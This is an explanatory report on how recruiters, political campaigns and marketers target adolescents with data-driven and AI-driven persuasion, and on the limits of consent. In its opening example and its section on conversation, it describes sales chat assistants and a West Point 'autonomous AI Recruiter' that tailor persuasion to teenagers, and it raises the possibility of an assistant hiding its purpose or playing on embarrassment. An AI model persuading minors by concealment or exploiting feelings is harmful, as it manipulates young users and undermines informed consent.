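# Targeted persuasion of adolescents by recruiters, campaigns and marketers, and the limits of consent for persuasive AI

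## How targeted persuasion works and what consent is supposed to do

Targeted persuasion means using data to decide who receives a message that aims to change what people believe, want or do. Armies use it to find recruits, colleges to find applicants, political campaigns to find supporters and companies to find customers. Some of these messages go to minors (people under 18), particularly adolescents, roughly those aged 11 to 17. The techniques are mostly the ones advertisers use on adults, but minors are a separate subject because their judgement is still developing and a parent may have a say in what they agree to. AI systems now help to pick the audience and write some of the messages, and they can also persuade people in conversation.

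Dana, an invented example, is sixteen and lives in Ohio. When she joined a video app, she entered a birth year that makes her nineteen. The app shows her an army enlistment advert between two clips. On another site, a political party's video about rents plays before a gaming clip, although she cannot vote for two more years. In her messaging app, she tells a skincare brand's chat assistant about acne that flares up before swimming competitions. The assistant replies with some sympathy, two questions and a link to a cleanser.

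The three senders reached Dana in different ways. The army paid to reach people who had opened a page about college money on its recruiting site, as Dana once had. This is microtargeting, the use of data about people to choose which narrow group or individual gets which message. The party had bought time on certain gaming videos and knew nothing about her. The skincare brand didn't have to find Dana, because she started the conversation with its assistant. The assistant is persuasive AI, a system that writes or speaks to change what a person believes, wants or does, often on someone else's behalf. Whether Dana notices this and responds critically depends on her persuasion knowledge, which is her ability to tell that someone is trying to persuade her, who it is, and what tactic they are using. It would be manipulation if the assistant persuaded her by hiding its purpose or playing on her embarrassment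 instead of giving her reasons.

### From data to inference

*The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026), a June report for the Center for Digital Democracy, divides AI-driven marketing to young people into six layers: data collection, profiling, targeting, creative generation, interaction and measurement. The layers form a loop, because the results of one campaign shape the next. The Center is an American advocacy group, and Kopp is arguing for regulation. Much of her account of how these systems work comes from the platforms' own documentation and the trade press, so it is better evidence of what advertisers can buy than of how the marketing affects teenagers.

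A platform first records what Dana does on it, such as which clips she finishes and which she skips. Other companies' websites can carry code that sends the platform a record of her visit, and advertisers increasingly send such records from their own servers, where browser settings and ad blockers have less effect. A company may link her laptop to her phone using an exact identifier such as an email address. Without one, it can infer from the network, the device and the hours of use that both devices probably belong to the same person.

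The next step is profiling, the automated use of personal data to infer a person's traits, interests or likely behaviour. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, an audit of TikTok, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) interpret the European Union's definition of profiling as depending on what a company does with data, regardless of how it obtained them. On that reading, profiling can include the use of facts that Dana volunteers.

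Much of what a platform infers about Dana comes from other people's behaviour. If earlier users who lingered on the same clips liked swimming, the platform can treat her as a swimmer before she has told it anything. Kopp reports that TikTok infers a new user's likely interests within a single session, and often an age range, from how long the user watches each video and whether they replay or skip it. Meta has acknowledged that it estimates users' ages from their behaviour. A platform may therefore treat Dana as older or younger than the birth year she typed implies.

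### Choosing the audience

From here on, targeting means only the advertiser's choice of an audience. Delivery is the platform's automated choice of who within that audience sees the advert. Advertisers have several targeting tools, which require quite different information.

| Method | What the advertiser supplies | How it could reach Dana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uploaded list | Emails, phone numbers or postal addresses, which the platform matches to accounts | Her email is on a sign-up sheet from a college fair |
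| Interest profile | A category such as "sports fans", which the platform fills from its own inferences | She watches a lot of swimming |
| Geofencing | A boundary on a map; the advert goes to phones inside it | She takes her phone to a careers day |
| Retargeting | Code on a site or app that recognises earlier visitors | She once opened the army's page on college money |
| Placement | A list of videos or channels | She watches a gaming channel that the party picked |

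*Marketing to Children Through Online Targeted Advertising* (Medjkoune, Goga and Senechal, 2023) describes Google's targeting options for YouTube, which include close equivalents of all five methods. Advertisers can target a location down to a radius of one kilometre around an address. Google classes uploaded lists as retargeting, but unlike retargeting, a list can reach people who have never had anything to do with the advertiser. Advertisers can combine the methods, but Google will not run an advert if it estimates the audience at fewer than 1,000 users.

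Many platforms also help advertisers reach people who are not on their lists. They offer lookalike audiences, in which software searches for users who behave like the people on an advertiser's list. An army that uploaded a list of last year's recruits, many of them just out of school, might reach a good number of people still in school. Kopp points out that if the behaviour of the people on the original list is associated with being a teenager, the lookalike audience will contain teenagers even if the marketer never mentions age.

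Placement, unlike the other methods, requires no data about the viewer. Google does not let advertisers select users under 18, but in autumn 2022 Medjkoune and colleagues bought adverts on videos that YouTube marks as suitable for children, and Google approved and showed them. In four of their seven campaigns they also added interest categories, and those adverts ran too. Age settings are one of several ways to reach young people, so advertisers barred from using them can still reach this audience through their choice of videos.

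### How delivery can find teenagers when nobody selects an age

Every time an advert slot opens on Dana's screen, the platform holds an auction among the adverts whose audience includes her. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination through Optimization* that a platform may weigh a relevance score as well as the bid. The score estimates how well the advert suits the user, so a more "relevant" advert can win with a lower bid.

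In a hypothetical example, an energy-drink company targets all adults in Ohio and bids one dollar per click. Accounts that behave like Dana's click on the advert 3% of the time, and other accounts 1% of the time. A platform that ranks adverts by the bid times the predicted click rate will value a showing at 3 cents on accounts like Dana's and 1 cent on others. If rival adverts are worth 2 cents everywhere, the drink company wins every auction for accounts like hers and loses the rest, so its audience is largely teenagers with false birth years. This can happen without anyone selecting teenagers or the software using age as a variable, as long as some pattern of behaviour is associated with both being sixteen and clicking.

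Real auctions are more complicated, because platforms also spread an advertiser's budget over time and avoid showing one advertiser's adverts to the same person in quick succession. The skew can still be very large. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook adverts, keeping the targeting constant and varying the content. Adverts on subjects like bodybuilding could go to an audience over 80% male, and adverts on subjects like cosmetics to one over 90% female. Budget also affected who saw an advert. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% male on a very low budget and under 45% male on a high one, as one would expect if other advertisers were bidding more for women.

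To find out why delivery differed, the researchers made pictures more than 98% transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square while the image data remained in the file. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture. Viewers could not see the pictures, so their reactions cannot have caused the difference. Facebook's software probably classified each image, predicted who would respond, and used that prediction from the start to choose who saw the advert.

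These experiments measured gender and race on one platform, but not age. Kopp argues that the same process concentrates adverts for fast food, games or cosmetic procedures on teenagers, but she infers this from how the process works. Her reasoning seems sound, since nothing in the auction is peculiar to gender, but it does not establish how often this happens or how strongly. The nearest evidence on age is indirect. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), a study of TikTok advertising, cites an earlier audit in which the adverts shown to two 18-year-old accounts were more alike than those shown to 13-year-old accounts. Advertisers' own age settings could explain that difference just as well as the platform's delivery could.

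The less an advertiser specifies, the more the platform decides who sees the ad. *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (2023) points out that delivery is likely to have more influence when the target audience is larger. A college that uploads 5,000 names leaves the platform little to choose, whereas the drink company left it nearly everything. Kopp describes a shift towards the drink company's approach in newer products such as Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max, where advertisers state a goal and the system treats their audience choices more as hints than as limits.

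A platform can interrupt this process for users it recognises as minors, but two sources differ on how far TikTok does so. TikTok stopped advertisers from using personalised targeting on American teenagers in July 2024, and Kopp contends that the underlying optimisation continued as before. Solarova and colleagues, who compared paired minor and adult accounts on TikTok, found no sign that the adverts TikTok sells followed the minors' interests, although commercial posts by influencers and brands did. Their audit covered only three pairs of accounts over ten days, but it measured what those accounts were shown, whereas Kopp is interpreting how the system works. The protection also covers only accounts that the platform takes to be a minor's, which excludes Dana's because it gives her age as nineteen.

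### Message, measurement and feedback

Advertisers once had to make one film and show it to everybody, but generative AI lets them produce many versions at low cost. Kopp cites an eight-second video for Milka chocolate whose background changes depending on the target consumer. The army in Dana's case could supply a dozen ad openings about college money, travel or fitness, and use the platform to find which one gets a response from accounts like hers.

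To work that out, the platform records any click, completed form or purchase that follows each showing. Determining whether the advert caused a purchase is harder, since some people would have bought the product anyway. In April 2025 Meta launched a tool that uses AI to estimate the difference the advert made. The platform then uses the results in its predictions for later auctions. If people with accounts like Dana's fill in enlistment forms at a high rate this week, more of them will see the advert next week.

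The advertiser's choice of outcome therefore matters a great deal, and Kopp calls such measurement choices "value choices". A campaign that optimises for completed forms will increasingly target people who tend to complete them, and a form filled in on impulse at midnight counts the same as one filled in after a month's thought.

### What conversation adds

Until now the platform has had to infer Dana's worries from her behaviour, but in a chat she states them. She told the skincare assistant about her acne and when it gets worse, details she probably wouldn't have put on a form. Unlike a banner advert, an assistant can also ask for more.

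The message can then change with every reply. Kopp explains that in many systems the underlying model keeps nothing from one message to the next. Each time, the application sends it the user's latest words, the recent conversation, any saved facts about the user and the operator's instructions. The model therefore bases its answer on both the brand's sales instructions and what Dana has confided. If she objects to the price, the next reply can suggest a smaller bottle. If she says she is embarrassed, it can reassure her before mentioning the cleanser. If the application saves facts between sessions, it can bring up the swimming again a month later.

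Such products are already on the market. In April 2026 Fenty Beauty launched Rose Amber, an AI adviser inside WhatsApp that the brand wants to feel "like a text from a friend". Snap's *The Future of Ads Is Conversational*, from the same month, introduces a format that lets companies run their own AI agents in Snapchat's Chat section. The first partner is the credit bureau Experian. A Snap executive describes the task as "designing formats that feel native to how people already talk". The announcement gives no minimum age for the format. According to Kopp, only a light-grey "Ad" label shows that the exchange is advertising.

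Other companies keep the advert more distinct from the answer. OpenAI places adverts at the bottom of ChatGPT's responses, and Kopp finds that most formats companies have disclosed so far are separable in this way. Walmart, however, has tested putting paid products inside the recommendations of its shopping assistant, Sparky. This makes persuasion knowledge harder to apply, because a reader can skip a box below the answer but has no obvious way to discount one sentence within it.

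A conversation can also supply data for adverts elsewhere. Since December 2025 Meta has used people's exchanges with its AI tools to personalise what they see across its apps. Meta lets advertisers target users it identifies as under 18 only by age and location, so those exchanges should not affect the adverts these users get. A teenager whose account lists an adult birth year does not get this protection unless Meta works out her real age.

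### What consent is supposed to do

Consent changes what someone else may do. A surgeon's cut, for example, would be an assault without the patient's agreement. Online, consent likewise makes it acceptable to use personal data in ways that would otherwise wrong the person.

The usual account, which owes a good deal to medical and research ethics, sets three conditions for valid consent:

- **Capacity.** The person can understand the choice and weigh what may follow from it.
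- **Information.** The person knows what they are agreeing to, who is asking and for what purpose.
- **Voluntariness.** The person agrees without coercion or manipulation, and can refuse at a tolerable cost.

For Dana, this would mean that she can understand what profiling is, that someone has told her whether her chats will shape her adverts, and that she could say no and still use the app to talk to her friends.

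Companies get permission to use a minor's data in one of three ways. The minor may give it personally, usually by tapping "agree" when opening an account. A parent or guardian may instead give parental consent. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, as Medjkoune and colleagues explain. Or the company may offer an opt-out, treating silence as agreement unless the minor or a parent objects. ChatGPT's adverts, which OpenAI launched for free users in February 2026, are personalised by default, though OpenAI says that during its test it shows no adverts to accounts it predicts belong to under-18s.

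These permissions mostly cover collecting and using data, the early part of the chain. Dana agreed to the video app's terms herself, under a false age, and at sixteen she is too old for the American parental-consent rule. Nobody asked her or her parents whether a party could run its video before the ones on a channel she watches, because that placement used no data about her.

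## What documents show about military and college recruiters

Recruiters can find Dana without the video app, because her school has her phone number. Any school district that takes money under the Every Student Succeeds Act, the main federal law on schools, must give that number to a military recruiter or a college that asks for it. Her parents can stop this by writing to the district, but the district doesn't have to ask them first.

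Military recruiting is better documented than most companies' marketing because the armed forces work through statutes, public contracts and official audits. These documents are good evidence of whom recruiters wanted to reach and how, and sometimes of what they paid. They seldom record which teenagers saw a message, and almost never record who enlisted because of it.

### Lists from schools and data brokers

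The rule on phone numbers, section 8528 of the Act (20 U.S.C. § 7908), also covers students' names and addresses. It requires districts to tell parents that they can object. Congress expressly barred districts from switching to an opt-in system, in which they would release details only if parents had agreed. The right to object passes from the parent to the student when the student turns 18.

A second statute gives further access to military recruiters only. Its current text, in PolicyRisk's *Enlistments*, covers email addresses and, since December 2025, mobile numbers. The same amendment cut districts' deadline to respond from 60 days to 30 and entitled recruiters to at least one in-person event, such as a careers fair, each school year. The stated purpose is to recruit students aged 17 or over, but the text does not limit the list to them. Under this statute, students as well as parents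 can object. If a district refuses access, the Defense Department must send an officer of at least colonel's rank, or a senior civilian, to negotiate at the district's offices. If that fails, the department notifies the state's governor.

According to *Defense Bill Will "Turbocharge" Surging Military Recruiting Numbers* (2025), the 2025 law also reclassified the Junior Reserve Officers' Training Corps, a programme for high school students, as part of the military, which lets recruiters contact its members directly.

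The Defense Department also keeps its own database on teenagers, called Joint Advertising, Market Research & Studies. It described the database in a Federal Register notice, *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2024). The department compiles records on people aged 16 to 18 and passes them to the military services for direct marketing. A record can include a teenager's school, grade point average, ethnicity, interest in the military, college plans and score band on the military's aptitude test. The sources include state motor vehicle offices and commercial data brokers. The department also uses the database to measure how well the lists it buys perform.

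The notice does not list schools among the database's sources, so a letter to the district would not remove Dana. She or her parents would have to write separately to an office in Alexandria, Virginia, giving her full name, date of birth and address. The department honours such a request for ten years, but it matches people partly by address, so she would have to write again if the family moved. It also has to keep her details in a suppression file to recognise and exclude her.

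In 2005 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and eight other groups objected to a proposed military recruiting database of up to 25 million people, some as young as 16. According to EPIC's *DOD Recruiting Database*, the plan included Social Security numbers, and the groups said it offered no way to opt out. The 2024 notice is an improvement because it describes an opt-out and does not list Social Security numbers among the data. However, it gives no figure for how many families know about the opt-out or use it.

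### Choosing a place and a day

In 2023 the Georgia Army National Guard, a part-time military force, sought a contractor to geofence 67 public high schools, which meant targeting adverts at phones within a mile of each campus. The Intercept's *Georgia National Guard Will Use Phone Location Tracking to Recruit High School Children* revealed the contract documents. The Guard wanted at least 3.5 million advert views and 250,000 clicks. The contractor would capture the identifiers of students' phones and show the owners more adverts later, including "after school hours when they are at home". The Guard also wanted adverts to reach parents, coaches and school counsellors.

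The campaign's stated audience was students in the last two years of high school who were 17 or over, but a geofence is a poor way to limit adverts to that group. The one around Hillgrove High School in Powder Springs would also take in an elementary school, and a middle school about a thousand feet away. Zach Edwards, a researcher who follows the advertising industry, told The Intercept that very few advertising networks distinguish between ages below 18. Younger children therefore probably received the adverts, but this is an inference from the map and from how the industry works, and nobody has published a count.

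The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that the Guard had awarded the contract in early April to Park Circle Technologies, a New Jersey company, for $470,783.78, and that the campaign was under way. The company's chief executive had no comment on whether it could avoid children's phones. The Guard could extend the one-year contract by four years if enough people clicked. A thirteen-year-old's click would count towards the extension as much as a school leaver's, unless the contractor could tell them apart.

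In 2018 the Guardian reported that the British Army had paid for Facebook adverts aimed at 16-year-olds on and around the day they received their results in GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at that age. The adverts suggested that an army career was still open to those disappointed by their grades. Sixteen-year-olds could join with a parent's consent. The adverts show whom the army targeted and when, but its motive is less clear. Many 16-year-olds decide what to do next on results day, so a careers advert is useful to them then. Some are also upset that day, and the message about grades was written for them.

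### Scoring people and talking to them

The Georgia Guard advertised to everyone inside a circular area, but the US Army has also tried ranking individuals, with software called Recruit 360. Maj. Gen. Johnny Davis, then head of Army Recruiting Command, described it at an event that Army Times covered in 2024. The software had begun reviewing 30 million files on potential applicants, using 1,700 variables to estimate whether each person was inclined to serve. Recruiters in five trial cities would get a more refined list of people to contact.

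Army Times presented this as relief from cold-calling high school students, which suggests that some of the files were on minors. However, Davis did not give the ages of the people in the files or name the supplier or the cities, and another general at the event put the average age of recent recruits at 22. The figures of 30 million and 1,700 therefore show the scale of the Army's ambition, but they are very little help in judging how many teenagers the software scored or whether its scores were any good.

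West Point, the Army's officer academy, went a step further and sought a system that would do the talking. In August 2025 it asked for bids to supply an "autonomous AI Recruiter" together with a network of high school students. DefenseScoop's *Army plans to use AI chatbots to help West Point recruit high school students* sets out the specification:

- The system would hold one-to-one exchanges with up to 32,500 students by text, phone, email and chat, at any hour and in at least 20 languages.
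- It would start conversations as well as answer questions.
- It would change both the content of its messages and the channel it used according to how each student behaved.
- The vendor would generate up to 7,500 inquiries from students who had opted in through its own platform.

The academy's stated goal was to raise the share of inquiries that become completed applications. It also required the contractor to handle personal information in line with the federal law on educational records. That requirement covers how a student's data is handled but not what the AI may say to persuade the student.

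West Point awarded the AI recruiter contract to Canopy Education in September 2025. HigherGov's *W911SD25PA086* (2025), an entry in a database of government contracts, lists it as a three-year purchase order worth up to $528,500. GovContractFinder's *AWARD NOTICE Autonomous Artificial Intelligence (AI) Recruiter Services* lists CollegeVine as the company's trade name. The Army's award notice was conditional on a signed contract, so the later purchase order is better evidence that the deal went through, though it doesn't show that the AI recruiter has spoken to any students.

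If the system did reach all 32,500 students, the full value of the order would come to about $16 per student, which is too little to pay a human recruiter to keep up a personal correspondence with each of them.

In December 2025 West Point also sought information from suppliers of school data and "insights into student behavior", according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought Notice K-12 Data Services* (2025). Such a notice shows interest but does not commit the academy to buying anything.

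Another Army chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, is easy to confuse with the West Point system. When the Army introduced it in 2006, it answered potential recruits' questions on the GoArmy website. *AI-Powered Chatbot Helps Streamline Recruiting* (2026), from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, says the current AI version answers recruiters' questions about regulations, waivers and paperwork. It has about 12,000 authorised users. It may make recruiters quicker, but it is not an example of an AI persuading teenagers.

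### Test data and the colleges

Colleges can ask districts for students' names and phone numbers under section 8528, but they can tell little from these about whether a student would suit them. Many have turned to the College Board, the nonprofit organisation that runs the SAT admissions test, to find suitable students. Colleges and scholarship programmes use its Student Search Service to buy the details of students who match criteria such as grades or intended subject. Much of this information came from questions that students answered when they registered for or sat a test.

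Many New York students took the College Board's tests in school, under contracts between the College Board and their schools or districts. State law bars contractors from making commercial use of student data they obtain this way. In February 2024 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a settlement in which the College Board agreed to pay $750,000 and to stop making money from data it acquired through such contracts. Her office found that in 2019 alone the organisation had licensed the information of more than 237,000 New York students who took its tests at school.

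The settlement is firmer evidence than a contract solicitation because it concerns data that was actually sold. However, it is an agreement between two parties, and no court ruled on the facts. The case also did not cover what the colleges then sent to those students or whether anyone applied as a result.

The setting may matter more to a student than the sum. Someone who fills in a form at a school desk, before a test that colleges will look at, could easily mistake the questions for part of the test. In the Georgia case, the recruiter followed students from school to their homes. In New York, students gave their data at school, and the persuasion happened later and elsewhere.

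### The recruiters' case

The American military relies on volunteers and has sometimes recruited too few. In the 2023 fiscal year, the Army missed its goal by about 15,300 recruits, the Navy by 7,500 and the Air Force by 2,900. These figures come from *Military Recruiting* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal spending for Congress. The Defense Department estimates that only about one in four Americans aged 17 to 24 can meet its entry requirements, so recruiters have to reach many people to find one who both qualifies and wants to join.

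Maj. Gen. Thomas Carden, who led the Georgia National Guard, defended the technology on practical grounds to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. He had 133 recruiter positions for 159 counties and thought that not using it would be a dereliction of duty. He called high school students his "target market". He argued that the military already advertised on billboards and in cinemas, where parents might not be present, and that nobody under 18 could join without a parent's signature. Carden had signed up at 17.

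Others argue that military recruiters should be able to reach students in their last years of school, because students are choosing careers then and colleges and employers are already recruiting them. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly, who sponsored the 2025 rules on access to schools, made this case in *Cornyn, Kelly Bill to Boost Military Service Recruiting Signed into Law* (2025). Cornyn wanted recruiters to have the same access as colleges and employers so that students could understand the benefits of service. Kelly, a Navy veteran, said that serving had given him purpose and direction when he was young, and that students who want to serve should be able to get accurate information.

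This is a good argument for a stall at a careers fair, where a student can see the uniform, ask about the drawbacks and walk on to the next table. It is a weaker argument for retargeting a student's phone at home in the evening, when the student may not know why the advert has appeared. Carden would presumably answer that shoe shops do the same, which is true, but enlisting, unlike buying shoes, places a person under military law.

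The more serious point in his favour is that a 17-year-old cannot enlist without a parent's signature, however persuasive the advert. Benjamin Lynde, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia who also joined the Guard at 17, replied that parents should be involved from the start. By the time a parent is asked to sign, a teenager may have spent a year or two getting used to the idea of enlisting. The contract papers cannot resolve the two men's disagreement about when parents should become involved.

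The argument that recruits are scarce has also weakened somewhat. Cornyn acknowledged in his announcement that enlistments had surged, and Congress widened recruiters' access anyway, though legislators could reasonably want to guard against the next shortfall. West Point, however, has no general shortage of applicants. DefenseScoop reports more than 13,700 for a class of about 1,230. The academy's case for an AI recruiter therefore has to rest on finding better-suited candidates across the country, which is the aim it described when it asked about school data.

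### How well the services measure their results

GAO's audit is the best public account of what the services know about their own advertising. It also shows that they intend to reach minors, which the Georgia papers left unclear. The Army's marketing plan targets people aged 16 to 28 in both paid and unpaid digital campaigns. The Navy's targets those aged 17 to 24. The Air Force aims its paid campaigns at people aged 18 to 24 but its unpaid ones, such as posts on recruiters' own accounts, at people aged 16 to 26. Nobody can enlist in the United States at 16, so advertising to 16-year-olds is meant to build an interest that recruiters can use later.

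The Navy advertises to 17-year-olds, but its guidance for staff on X, formerly Twitter, includes minors among the people whose comments they should not engage with.

GAO found that all the services used statistical models to estimate which kinds of advertising led people to enlist, and that all tracked their campaigns as they ran. The Army, Navy and Marine Corps could link signed contracts to particular marketing efforts. The Air Force could do this only partly, because its computer system let users change the recorded source of a lead (a person who has left contact details).

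The services did worse on their broader goals. The Navy, for example, wanted to overcome a perception that it was unsafe and had survey data on that perception, but it had never set a numerical target. GAO has since reported that the Navy and Marine Corps have fixed this weakness, while the Air Force does not expect to finish its overhaul until November 2027.

Even when a service can trace an enlistment contract to an advert, the advert may not have influenced the recruit's decision to join. The Marine Corps mainly credits the last marketing effort that a recruit is known to have responded to. That could be an advert that someone who had already decided to join clicked because it was the quickest way to the form.

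The Navy's figures have a similar problem. In the 2023 fiscal year, it raised its monthly media spending from $2–3 million to $7–9 million. Views of its recruiting website rose by 79%, leads by 46%, and signed contracts that it traced to those leads by 11%. These results are consistent with adverts that are much better at attracting attention than at producing recruits. There was no comparison group, so even the 11% rise could be partly due to other changes that year.

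The Army also tested microtargeting. In 2021 it extended a pilot from Chicago to five more cities to find the most effective combinations of message and channel, and it ended the work by 2022. GAO lists the pilot among efforts and events connected with a fall in signed contracts, but does not make clear whether the fall came from the pilot or from its ending. GAO does not break down any of these results by age, so they cannot show whether a 17-year-old is easier to persuade than a 24-year-old.

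## What is known about political campaigns and people too young to vote

Political parties don't have to put their advertising out to public tender, as the Georgia National Guard did, so outsiders rarely see a document that names the audience a party wanted to reach. They rely mostly on advert libraries, searchable archives in which platforms publish political adverts with some figures on who saw them. The libraries can show that an advert reached teenagers, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone targeted them.

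### Adverts that reached British teenagers

Sky News' *Teens exposed to highly charged political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (2019) reported on 208 British political adverts that the two platforms showed to people aged 13 to 17. Researchers found them with ad.watch, a tool that displays data from Facebook's ad library. The Conservatives placed 102, mostly featuring Boris Johnson, the new prime minister. Labour placed only four, but two of these pictured the politician Nigel Farage next to the far-right activist Tommy Robinson and urged users to share the advert. Many of the 208 called on people to vote in the European elections, though nobody under 18 could.

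The parties may not have targeted teenagers on purpose, as Nayantara Ranganathan, one of the tool's two creators, pointed out to Sky News. If an advertiser doesn't limit the age range, an ad can reach minors who live in the targeted region or have the targeted interests. She called such minors "collateral recipients". Labour said that it used Facebook's tool to target only people aged 18 and over. The library's figures seem inconsistent with that, because the setting should have excluded any account that Facebook itself counted as under 18.

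The number of adverts is also a poor guide to how many teenagers saw them. Facebook told Sky News that several of the adverts had received impressions from "less than 1% of under-18s". Taken literally, this is a share of all under-18s on the platform, which could still be a large number. Facebook may have meant that under-18s made up less than 1% of each advert's audience, which could be very few.

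The figures also group everyone from 13 to 17 together, although a party has an obvious reason to address someone who will be 18 by polling day and much less reason to address a 13-year-old. Teenagers like Dana, whose account lists her age as nineteen, would be counted as adults. Test accounts could in principle fill some of these gaps, but Solarova and colleagues had to drop the politics accounts from their TikTok audit.

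### Lists of voters and the 2020 experiment

American campaigns do much of their targeting with data they already hold. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, used Meta's internal data to study the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. About 62% of the political adverts shown to their Facebook comparison group were "list-targeted", meaning that the advertiser had supplied data about the people it wanted to reach. On Instagram the share was 71%. (These are shares of impressions, so an advert shown twice counts twice.)

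Campaigns that start from voter lists probably reach few minors, because the people on those lists are mostly adults. This is an inference, since Allcott and colleagues studied adults and did not count impressions on younger users. It also applies to only some list-targeted adverts, because that category includes retargeting audiences, which accounted for 25% of all political impressions on Facebook, and lookalike audiences, which accounted for 20%. A teenager can be in either audience without being on an electoral register. The two figures overlap because most list-targeted adverts combined several methods.

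The same study is the best available test of the combined effect of such adverts. The researchers randomly chose some of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users and replaced all political adverts in their feeds with other adverts for the six weeks. For another group on Facebook, they removed only the list-targeted ones. Facebook users who kept their political adverts saw an average of 23 a week.

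Removing the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations, opinions of the candidates or belief that the election was legitimate. The estimates were precise. The researchers could rule out an effect on knowledge larger than 0.043 standard deviations; for comparison, graduates in the sample scored 0.67 standard deviations above non-graduates. People who lost only the list-targeted adverts were slightly more likely to vote for Donald Trump, but the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested, and people who lost all their political adverts showed no such shift.

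One likely reason for the null results is that campaigns mostly advertised to their own supporters. Democrats and Republicans mainly saw adverts from their own party, and undecided voters saw fewer political adverts than decided voters. Of the presidential adverts shown on Facebook, 46% were meant to raise donations and only 26% to persuade.

This makes it less likely that a few weeks of adverts in a feed would transform a teenager's politics, but it is weak evidence about teenagers. An adult partisan who sees another advert from her own party is unlikely to change her views much, while a 15-year-old may not have a party yet. Allcott and colleagues note that effects may be larger earlier in a campaign or in elections that get less coverage. Removing adverts from a feed also doesn't test what a political chatbot can do in conversation, which other researchers have tested directly.

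### What teenagers see and trust

Adverts are only part of the politics that teenagers see online. In November 2025 the British online safety organisation Internet Matters surveyed 573 people aged 13 to 17. *Preparing young voters in today's online information environment*, which it wrote with the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports that 78% of them had seen content about news, politics or current affairs online. The share was 74% at ages 13 and 14 and 81% at 15 to 17, so most had seen such content well before they could vote.

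Among teenagers who saw political information, 53% were confident they could tell whether it was true, but fewer than four in ten were confident that others their age could. Only 44% of parents believed their own child could reliably tell true information from false. Internet Matters did not test whether the confident teenagers were right. Its questions also covered news and politics in general, so the answers don't show how many teenagers had seen a party's advert or recognised it as one.

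More than 60% of the teenagers said they ignored what parties and politicians say because they were unsure whether they could trust them. This habit may protect a teenager from a misleading advert, but it would also make her miss accurate information about a party's plans for rents, which matters more if she is about to get a vote.

### The European Union's age rule

The European Union now has a rule written for this problem. Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It covers both targeting and delivery when they use personal data, and it permits them only under certain conditions:

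- The data must come from the person concerned, so a party can't buy it from a broker.
- The person must have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- Refusing must be as easy as agreeing, and must not cost the person access to the service.
- Profiling must not use sensitive data such as political opinions or religion, even with consent. This includes a guess about someone's politics from the pages she visits.

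Parties can still send newsletters to members and former members who gave them their details. For everyone else, the consent rule is strict enough that Pulse-Z, a European news site, judged it nearly impossible to build a legal database of potential voters.

These conditions correspond closely to two of the usual requirements for valid consent, information and voluntariness. For capacity, the regulation uses age, and forbids targeting anyone "known with reasonable certainty to be at least one year under the voting age". National rules set the voting age, so a campaign can be allowed to target a teenager in one country but not a teenager of the same age in another.

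| Age | Where people vote at 16 | Where people vote at 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | Less than a year too young: targeting possible with consent | Targeting forbidden |
| 16 | A voter: targeting possible with consent | Targeting forbidden |
| 17 | A voter: targeting possible with consent | Less than a year too young: targeting possible with consent |

The table measures the year from the exact date of birth, so the ban ends just after a person's 15th birthday in the first case and just after the 17th in the second. Someone counting in whole years could argue that a 17-year-old is one year under 18 and still protected. Measuring from the date of birth seems more natural, and the result is sensible because people less than a year below the voting age may well be eligible by the next election.

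Dana's false birth year would defeat the age rule, since the platform would think she is nineteen, not sixteen. The rule's wording also gives companies little incentive to check users' ages. The consent rule would still protect her. If she lived in the EU and had never agreed to political targeting, a party could not use her data to reach her at any age. Neither rule clearly covers the advert Dana saw, which a party had placed on gaming videos. If the platform used no personal data to decide who saw it, neither rule would apply.

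The largest platforms have avoided these questions by ending political advertising in the European Union. Google's *European Union (EU) political advertising* bars adverts by or for political actors and adverts designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation, so the policy also affects advocacy groups. Meta stopped taking political adverts in the EU in October 2025. EU users of any age, including 16-year-olds who can vote, therefore get no paid party adverts on YouTube or Instagram. Parties can still post there for free.

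Researchers have also lost a potential source of information. Euronews (2025) explained that the regulation requires each political advert to carry a notice disclosing the sponsor, the amount paid and any use of targeting techniques. Publishers must keep these notices for seven years, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. Researchers could have used the notices to answer some of the questions that Sky News was left with in 2019, but Google and Meta now have no new political adverts in the EU to disclose.

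### Votes at 16 in Britain

Britain, which is outside the EU, is instead moving to give more teenagers the vote. The Representation of the People Bill would lower the voting age to 16 for all UK elections and let people register from 14. Sixteen-year-olds can already vote in devolved elections in Scotland and Wales, but the age for general elections is still 18. The House of Commons held its final vote on the bill on 2 September 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). On 24 November the House of Lords was examining it in committee, with further stages to come, according to *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026), an update from BOVF, a group for British voters abroad.

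The bill would give parties a good reason to court people they could previously ignore, especially in close seats. The House of Lords Library found 120 constituencies, about 18% of the total, where 16- and 17-year-olds outnumbered the winning margin in 2024. These teenagers would not necessarily have changed the results, since many would not have voted and the rest would have split between parties.

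It would be hard to object to parties contacting these new voters at all, since people need to hear from candidates to choose between them, and first-time voters have no past elections to go on. Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Votes at 16 (2026)* (2026), a campaign group's case for the change, reports that 65.4% of people aged 18 to 24 said they had voted in 2024, against 88.6% of those aged 66 and over. If parties could not reach 16-year-olds, the turnout gap might well extend to them. Anne Longfield, who as England's Children's Commissioner criticised the 2019 adverts, told Sky News that she had no problem with children receiving information about politics. She objected to targeting them with biased and extreme material, and doubted that they knew how companies were using their data.

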